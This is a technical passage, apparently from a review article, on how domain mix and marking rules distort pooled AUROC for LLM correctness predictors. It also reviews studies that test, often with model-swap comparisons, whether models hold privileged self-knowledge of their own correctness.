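The ranking can change if the same property affects both the correctness marks and the predictors' scores. Santilli and colleagues show this for answer length, using four models and four datasets. Some common marking rules measure word overlap in a way that favours short answers. Sequence probability also favours short answers, so these rules tend to accept the answers it scores highly, which inflates its AUROC. Length alone competed well with real uncertainty scores under several such rules, but ranked last when a language model judged the answers.

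They prove that the problem arises for any property that influences both the score and the marking errors, and a domain can be such a property. Suppose a model gets 60% of both science and history questions right. The marking is perfect for science but rejects a random third of the correct history answers because names and titles have many spellings, so the model's measured accuracy on history is 40%. A predictor that scores all science questions above all history questions then has a true AUROC of 0.50 but a measured AUROC of 0.60.

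Within history, these random marking errors pull AUROCs toward 0.50 but don't change the expected ranking of predictors. On the pooled set, they give an advantage to any predictor whose offset gives science higher scores. Marking errors that don't change the expected ranking within any domain can therefore still change it after pooling.

Real marking rules do vary this much between datasets. Santilli and colleagues had people judge 450 answers and measured how well automatic marking agreed with them, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For the word-overlap measure ROUGE-L, a pass mark of 0.1 gave a kappa of 0.41 to 0.47 on TriviaQA but only 0.10 to 0.13 on SimpleQA. Raising the pass mark to 0.3 reversed the order, giving a kappa of 0.07 to 0.09 on TriviaQA and 0.38 to 0.48 on SimpleQA.

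A language model used as a judge agreed with people much more closely, with a kappa of at least 0.68 on each dataset. But Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model also supplies the uncertainty score, its judging errors may be related to that score.

Limits on answer length can have the same effect as a faulty marking rule. In its test, Qwen3-1.7B had only 16 tokens for each MMLU answer and usually did not begin with the letter of the option it chose. The marking program could not read 169 of the 255 answers and counted them as wrong, and these made up most of the 193 MMLU errors.

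### What a leaderboard should publish

A leaderboard that ranks predictors by pooled AUROC should show how many questions come from each domain and what share of them the model gets right. It should also describe the marking rule and report how often people disagree with its marks in a sample of answers from each domain. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a domain is hard for the model or just hard to mark.

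Evaluations should report each predictor's AUROC within every domain, along with the numbers of correct and wrong answers. These results may be enough for developers who can set a separate threshold in each domain. Ye and colleagues argue that separate thresholds are usually impractical for function calling. Developers who use a single threshold also need to know how the predictor ranks answers from different domains against each other.

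With four domains, each predictor has 16 AUROCs, one for each pairing of a correct answer's domain with a wrong answer's domain. Readers can combine these with the base rates to compute the pooled AUROC for their own mix of domains. MMLU's 57 subjects would require 3,249 values per predictor, so releasing every answer's score, mark and domain label would be simpler.

The leaderboard should then show the range of mixes over which each ranking holds. For example, Y ranks above X when science makes up 11% to 89% of the questions. With more than two domains, the leaderboard could give the smallest share of questions that would have to move to other domains to change the order. For X and Y, starting from an equal mix, that share is 39%. As with domain labels, the organisers should decide which mixes are realistic before they see the results.

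Such a range is exact for the questions in the benchmark, but less certain for new questions from the same domains. Movahhedrad and colleagues simulated their three-domain example, where the true deficit at an equal mix is 0.042, and computed error margins that hold for all mixes at once. With 2,000 questions per domain, the margins were too wide to confirm the reversal in any of 500 simulations. With 32,000 per domain, they were narrow enough to confirm it in all 500.

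## When knowing a domain's accuracy counts as self-knowledge

Per-domain results show how much of a predictor's pooled AUROC comes from recognising the domain, but researchers disagree about whether that part counts as self-knowledge. In the science and history example, a model that knows its accuracy in each domain can abstain on history, which raises the accuracy of its answers from 50% to 80%. That knowledge is useful, but anyone could get it from a table of the model's test results.

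### The two arguments

Knowing a domain's accuracy arguably counts as self-knowledge, because the model is weak at history and its low scores for history questions correctly reflect that. Kadavath and colleagues define self-knowledge broadly enough to include an AI system's accurate predictions about its own behaviour, so a correct forecast of poor history results would qualify. Abstention also requires comparisons between subjects, so a measure that ignores them leaves out part of the task.

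The argument against counting knowledge of a domain's accuracy as self-knowledge is based on the source of that knowledge. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), a preprint, holds that a model with access to its own internal state should judge that state better than another model can from the same external information. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), later published at the ICLR conference, defines introspection similarly. Under its definition, a model knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model with access to the first model's training data does not.

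One of their examples is the statement "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication". If the model's training included many corrections of its multiplication, another model could draw the same conclusion from those corrections. If it included none, the statement could be introspective. So the same true statement may or may not be introspective, depending on how the model came to produce it.

For a trained probe, the first premise of the argument in favour is weak, because the base rate comes from the correctness labels that researchers train the probe on. Suppose a model is weak in history, and researchers train a probe on its hidden states but use the correctness labels of another model that is strong in history. The probe would then give history questions high scores. It gets the topic from the hidden states, but it can only get the model's weakness in that topic from the model's own labels.

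Stated confidence doesn't require graded answers, so it could show that the model itself has information about its weak subjects. In the preprint *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this on MMLU with nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning. They asked the models to predict their accuracy in each subject and compared the predictions with measured accuracy on 23 subjects.

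| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's accuracy by subject |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given only a description of the task | 0.06 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact questions | 0.43 |
| The model on capable AI agents in general, shown the exact questions | 0.40 |
| Other models on themselves, shown the exact questions | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured accuracy | 0.83 |

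Without seeing the questions, the models could barely tell which subjects they were weak in. Seeing the questions helped almost as much when they were predicting for AI agents in general as when they were predicting for themselves. A model's forecast that it will do badly in history can therefore be true without reflecting anything specific to that model.

The argument against also has a weakness, because a table of results covers only subjects that somebody has tested and so offers little help with a new kind of question. A model that recognised it was bad at such questions would provide information that the table lacks.

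Ashuach and colleagues found that outsiders can predict success on individual questions as well as on whole subjects, because models tend to know the same facts. A rule that excludes everything an outsider could know would therefore exclude much of a predictor's skill within a domain, along with its knowledge of the domain's accuracy.

### Three claims and their tests

Much of the disagreement disappears once researchers say what they are claiming for a predictor.

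| Claim | Test | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| It is useful on a stated mix of questions | Pooled AUROC on that mix, or the accuracy of the answers it accepts | A domain-only predictor |
| It tells known from unknown questions inside a domain | Within-domain AUROC | Chance (0.50) and a question-only baseline |
| It uses information specific to this model | Model-swap test | The same kind of predictor on another model |

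A predictor can support any of these claims without supporting the others. The domain-only predictor is useful on the mixed questions but can't separate questions within history. A probe on another model's hidden states may separate them well, but it has no access to the tested model.

Information about a domain can also be specific to one model. Suppose a second model has the opposite strengths, answering 20% of science questions and 80% of history questions correctly, and each model's confidence equals its own accuracy in the subject. In predicting which of the first model's answers are correct, the first model's confidence has a pooled AUROC of 0.80 and the second model's has 0.20. Neither model's confidence can rank questions within a subject, but each reflects that model's own strengths.

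Seo and colleagues' AQE doesn't test this last claim, because its baseline is a small text encoder, whereas a model-swap test uses another model of similar ability.

### When pooled AUROC is the right measure

Pooled AUROC is an appropriate measure of usefulness if the system ranks all questions together and the test has the same mix of domains as actual use. For example, a help service that can pass only a tenth of incoming questions to its staff has to decide whether a doubtful science answer needs checking more than a doubtful history answer. Within-domain AUROC doesn't measure how well it makes that comparison.

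Such a service should still compare the predictor with one that uses only the domain, because looking up a subject's base rate takes almost no computation. If both have a pooled AUROC of 0.80, the service gains little from running the probe. Once the service has chosen a threshold, it should also report the accuracy of the answers that score above it, since AUROC averages over thresholds the service will never use.

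Routing questions between models needs a different test, because it depends on which model is more likely to answer each question correctly. If two models both get 80% of science questions and 20% of history questions right, sending history questions from one to the other doesn't improve accuracy, even though a domain-only predictor has a pooled AUROC of 0.80 for each model. If the models instead had the opposite strengths described above, sending each question to whichever model is more confident would raise accuracy from 50% to 80%.

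### How the model-swap test works

In a model-swap test, researchers predict a target model's marks twice, once with the target itself and once with another model. If they use stated confidence without training, the target's knowledge of its own weak subjects can help it beat the other model. If they train both predictors on the target's marks, both can learn the target's base rates, so any advantage for the target has to come from something else in its internal states.

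A single comparison can mislead, because one model may be better at predicting correctness in general. Researchers therefore need the swap in both directions. Let *A<sub>ij</sub>* be the AUROC when model *i* predicts model *j*'s marks. The average self-advantage is

$$s=\tfrac12\big[(A_{11}-A_{21})+(A_{22}-A_{12})\big]$$

If model 1 predicts both models better than model 2 does, and by the same amount, that amount cancels. Any difference in how easy the two models are to predict also cancels.

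Kadavath and colleagues ran such a test in 2022 to find out whether their "probability that I know" head measured more than a question's difficulty. They took two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different training text, and trained each to predict whether it and the other model would answer trivia questions correctly. Both predicted A's correctness about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.8633 for A and 0.8631 for B. B predicted its own correctness better than A did, with an AUROC of 0.8717 compared with 0.8460. On average, AUROC was 0.013 higher when a model predicted its own correctness than when it predicted the other's.

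They also compared the two models' scores on questions that only one model got right, with each model's head trained on that model's own marks. On the 650 questions that only A answered correctly, A's average score was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On the 826 that only B answered correctly, A's was 0.408 and B's was 0.477. The scores contain some information about the particular model, but only a little.

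### Twenty models' confidence

In their May 2026 preprint *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting examined the stated confidence of 20 models on six benchmarks covering factual recall, general academic knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. They asked each model to say yes or no to whether it could answer a question, and separately marked its answer.

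Two models may rank questions similarly by difficulty even if one answers yes far more often. Moran and Whiting therefore assumed that a model answers yes when its confidence, a hidden continuous variable, passes its own threshold, and they estimated how confidence correlates between models. On SQuAD, used without its source passages to test factual recall, a single shared factor explained about 55% of the variation. The models seemed to share much the same scale of difficulty for factual questions but have different thresholds.

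The pattern was weaker on MMLU-Pro and the legal benchmark, where three or four factors mattered. Moran and Whiting treat the factor results for mathematics and programming as exploratory because the data violated an assumption of the method.

Their second analysis comes closer to testing self-knowledge. For each pair of models, they test whether the model that is more confident about a question is also more likely to get it right. They call this pairwise calibration and measure it with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation on which 0 means no relation. The average was only 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH.

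Even these small values may not reflect self-knowledge. Suppose one model gets every question wrong and always says it can't answer. The differences in confidence and marks between the two models then depend only on the other model's confidence and marks. Pairwise calibration will be positive if the other model simply recognises hard questions.

Moran and Whiting therefore restricted the comparison to pairs of models with similar overall accuracy. Pairwise calibration disappeared on every benchmark except MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Models with the same overall accuracy can still be strong in different subjects. If their confidence had reflected those strengths, pairwise calibration could have remained positive on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. This result is evidence against model-specific knowledge of both domains and single questions.

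On MATH, the effect came from pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model, where the median tau was 0.129. Pairs of the same type showed no significant effect. Many of the reasoning models had solved the problem while deciding whether they could. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge because they want an assessment made without attempting the task. A developer could still use such an assessment for routing, but it would require the compute for an attempted solution.

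They also tested whether a model's own confidence predicted its correctness better than the average yes/no judgement of all the models did. This time they measured confidence by asking one representative model per benchmark (two on SQuAD) 20 times and taking its share of yes answers. The average predicted correctness better in six of seven tests. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.750 for the average and 0.622 for the model's own confidence. In the seventh test they were nearly equal, at 0.630 and 0.632. But averaging many models cancels individual errors, so the average could predict better even if each model had some private information. Comparing a model with one other model at a time is a fairer test.

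### Training models to predict each other

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) carried out that swap with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They trained each model to predict which MMLU questions each of the two models answered correctly, once from the question alone and once with the answer as well. The table shows the AUROCs.

| Predictor and input | Qwen's marks | Llama's marks |
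|---|---|---|
| Qwen, question only | 0.763 | 0.753 |
| Llama, question only | 0.732 | 0.747 |
| Qwen, question and answer | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Llama, question and answer | 0.784 | 0.788 |

Qwen predicted Llama's marks slightly better than Llama did, even without seeing the answers. When it could see the answers, its lead grew to 0.087. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more about the subject, which helps it recognise a wrong answer. They conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness.

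The study's main comparison uses accuracy, which is weak evidence for that conclusion. Llama and Qwen each predicted, from the question alone, whether Llama's answer would be marked correct. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. But Llama answered 78.3% of the MMLU questions correctly, so a rule that always predicts "correct" would do about as well as either model.

The AUROCs are more informative. When predictions use only the question, the average self-advantage is about 0.01, similar to the value from Kadavath and colleagues' experiment. Two comparisons between smaller models give 0.009 and 0.005. With roughly 580 wrong answers in the Qwen test set, each AUROC for Qwen's marks has a margin of error of about 0.02, so an advantage of this size could be either noise or a small real effect.

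Once the answer is available, the self-advantage falls to about −0.02. A model may judge its own answer poorly because the knowledge gap that caused a mistake also keeps it from noticing the mistake. Another model may not have the same gap.

Xiao and colleagues also tested five smaller models without training, in case training had hidden a difference. The average AUROC was 0.685 when models predicted their own correctness and 0.694 when they predicted another model's. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of correctness for all five.

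The researchers then trained one Qwen3-8B model on the graded answers of eight models. It predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a version trained only on Qwen3-8B's answers. The broader model had about eight times as much training data, so the difference doesn't isolate the value of other models' answers. The results do show that a predictor can be useful without self-knowledge. In a test that allowed 5% errors among accepted answers, the broader model's predictions gave 30.0% more coverage than Llama3-70B's own confidence.

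### Studies that find a self-advantage

The largest advantage comes from an experiment in which Binder and colleagues asked models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether the answer would be an even number or what its second character would be. The models had to reply without writing out their reasoning. Before training, they did about as well as a rule that always gives the most common reply. Training GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%.

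They then trained other models on the same number of examples of the target's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with an accuracy 17 percentage points higher than GPT-4o achieved when predicting Llama's behaviour, although GPT-4o was the stronger model. When they changed a model's behaviour by further training, its predictions changed to match. The advantage did not extend to long outputs such as stories, or to related tests of self-awareness.

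In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a preprint, a separate model tried to predict a target model's behaviour using either the target's own explanation or one written by another model that saw only the target's inputs and outputs. The target's own explanations helped more in every model family, even when the other explainer was stronger. Access to the target's reasoning text may explain some of this advantage, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such text, also showed a significant advantage.

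Results from tests of behaviour are mixed. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), also a preprint, researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how they and each other would behave under changed prompts. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. Blandfort and Pawar also found that training a model on its own record changes its behaviour, so its predictions partly describe the model as it was before training.

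Predicting behaviour also differs from predicting correctness. A model could work out internally that it will answer "1912" and correctly report that its answer will be even, without having any indication that the right date is 1913. Blandfort and Pawar make a similar point about their MMLU test, where a model needs to know the correct answer as well as its own.

For correctness, the best evidence of an advantage comes from the test by Ashuach and colleagues on factual questions that only one of two models gets right. The tested model's own probe leads by 5%, but this appears to be a share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC, and the differences in AUROC are smaller. In an extended test with four models and three factual datasets, the model's own probe was ahead in 11 of 12 cases, by at most 0.034 when averaged over layers. Nine of the 12 differences were statistically significant.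 At the best layers, the lead reached 0.081.

The advantage was close to zero in the early layers and became reliable from about layers 10 to 15 onward. This fits an explanation based on recall, since early layers mostly represent the wording of the question, which any model can read. Mathematics showed no consistent advantage at any depth.

Questions on which models disagree are also unusually hard. Ashuach and colleagues reply that greater difficulty should hurt both probes equally, but performance fell more for the probe on the other model. Part of that drop, however, may come from the test's penalty for learning what the other model knows.

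### What a negative result can miss

A model with a 90% chance of success on one question and 60% on another may answer yes to both, so a yes/no answer can hide the difference. Moran and Whiting acknowledge this limit, and their repeated sampling reduces it, but only if the model's uncertainty sometimes changes its answer.

A simple classifier counted features such as hedging words in the question and in the text that the model wrote before saying yes or no. It beat the model's own sampled confidence on three of the six benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, its AUROC was 0.706, against 0.632 for sampled confidence. The question features alone reached 0.635, so most of the improvement came from the model's text. However, the classifier was trained on graded answers, and another model's text might have worked just as well.

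Hidden states may contain still more, as the results on factual questions suggest. But a probe can pick up the model's opinion of an answer instead of the answer's correctness. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026), a preprint, separates the two with cases where the model rejects a correct answer or endorses a wrong one. The probes were directions computed from the difference between the average hidden states for correct and wrong answers. After the early layers, they usually scored endorsed wrong answers higher than rejected correct ones. Such a probe uses information about the particular model, but it fails where the model misjudges its own answer.

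The models in a swap test may also have the same gaps in their knowledge. If they were trained on similar text, each can correctly predict its own weakness in history and predict the other's equally well. A self-advantage of zero then shows only that the information isn't specific to one model.

Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much there is for a model to know about itself in particular. Let *r* be the correlation between its accuracy by subject and the average accuracy of other models, and let *c* be the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach, given the noise in the measurements. The model-specific share of the variation is

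$$1-\left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

For accuracy on MMLU subjects, this share is only about 0.04. Since *r* averages 0.83, even perfect knowledge of a model's own accuracy on each subject would raise the correlation only to about 0.85. MMLU subjects are therefore poorly suited to testing for model-specific knowledge of domains. The estimated share depends on which models researchers compare, and would rise if they included models with different strengths.

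A better test would use models trained on deliberately different text, as Kadavath and colleagues did, but would leave whole subjects out of one model's training data. If one model's data included little about medieval charters and the other's included little about chemistry, their base rates would differ for a known reason. Researchers could then ask both models for their confidence, without showing them any grades for their answers, and check whether each reports lower confidence in the subject its training data lacked.
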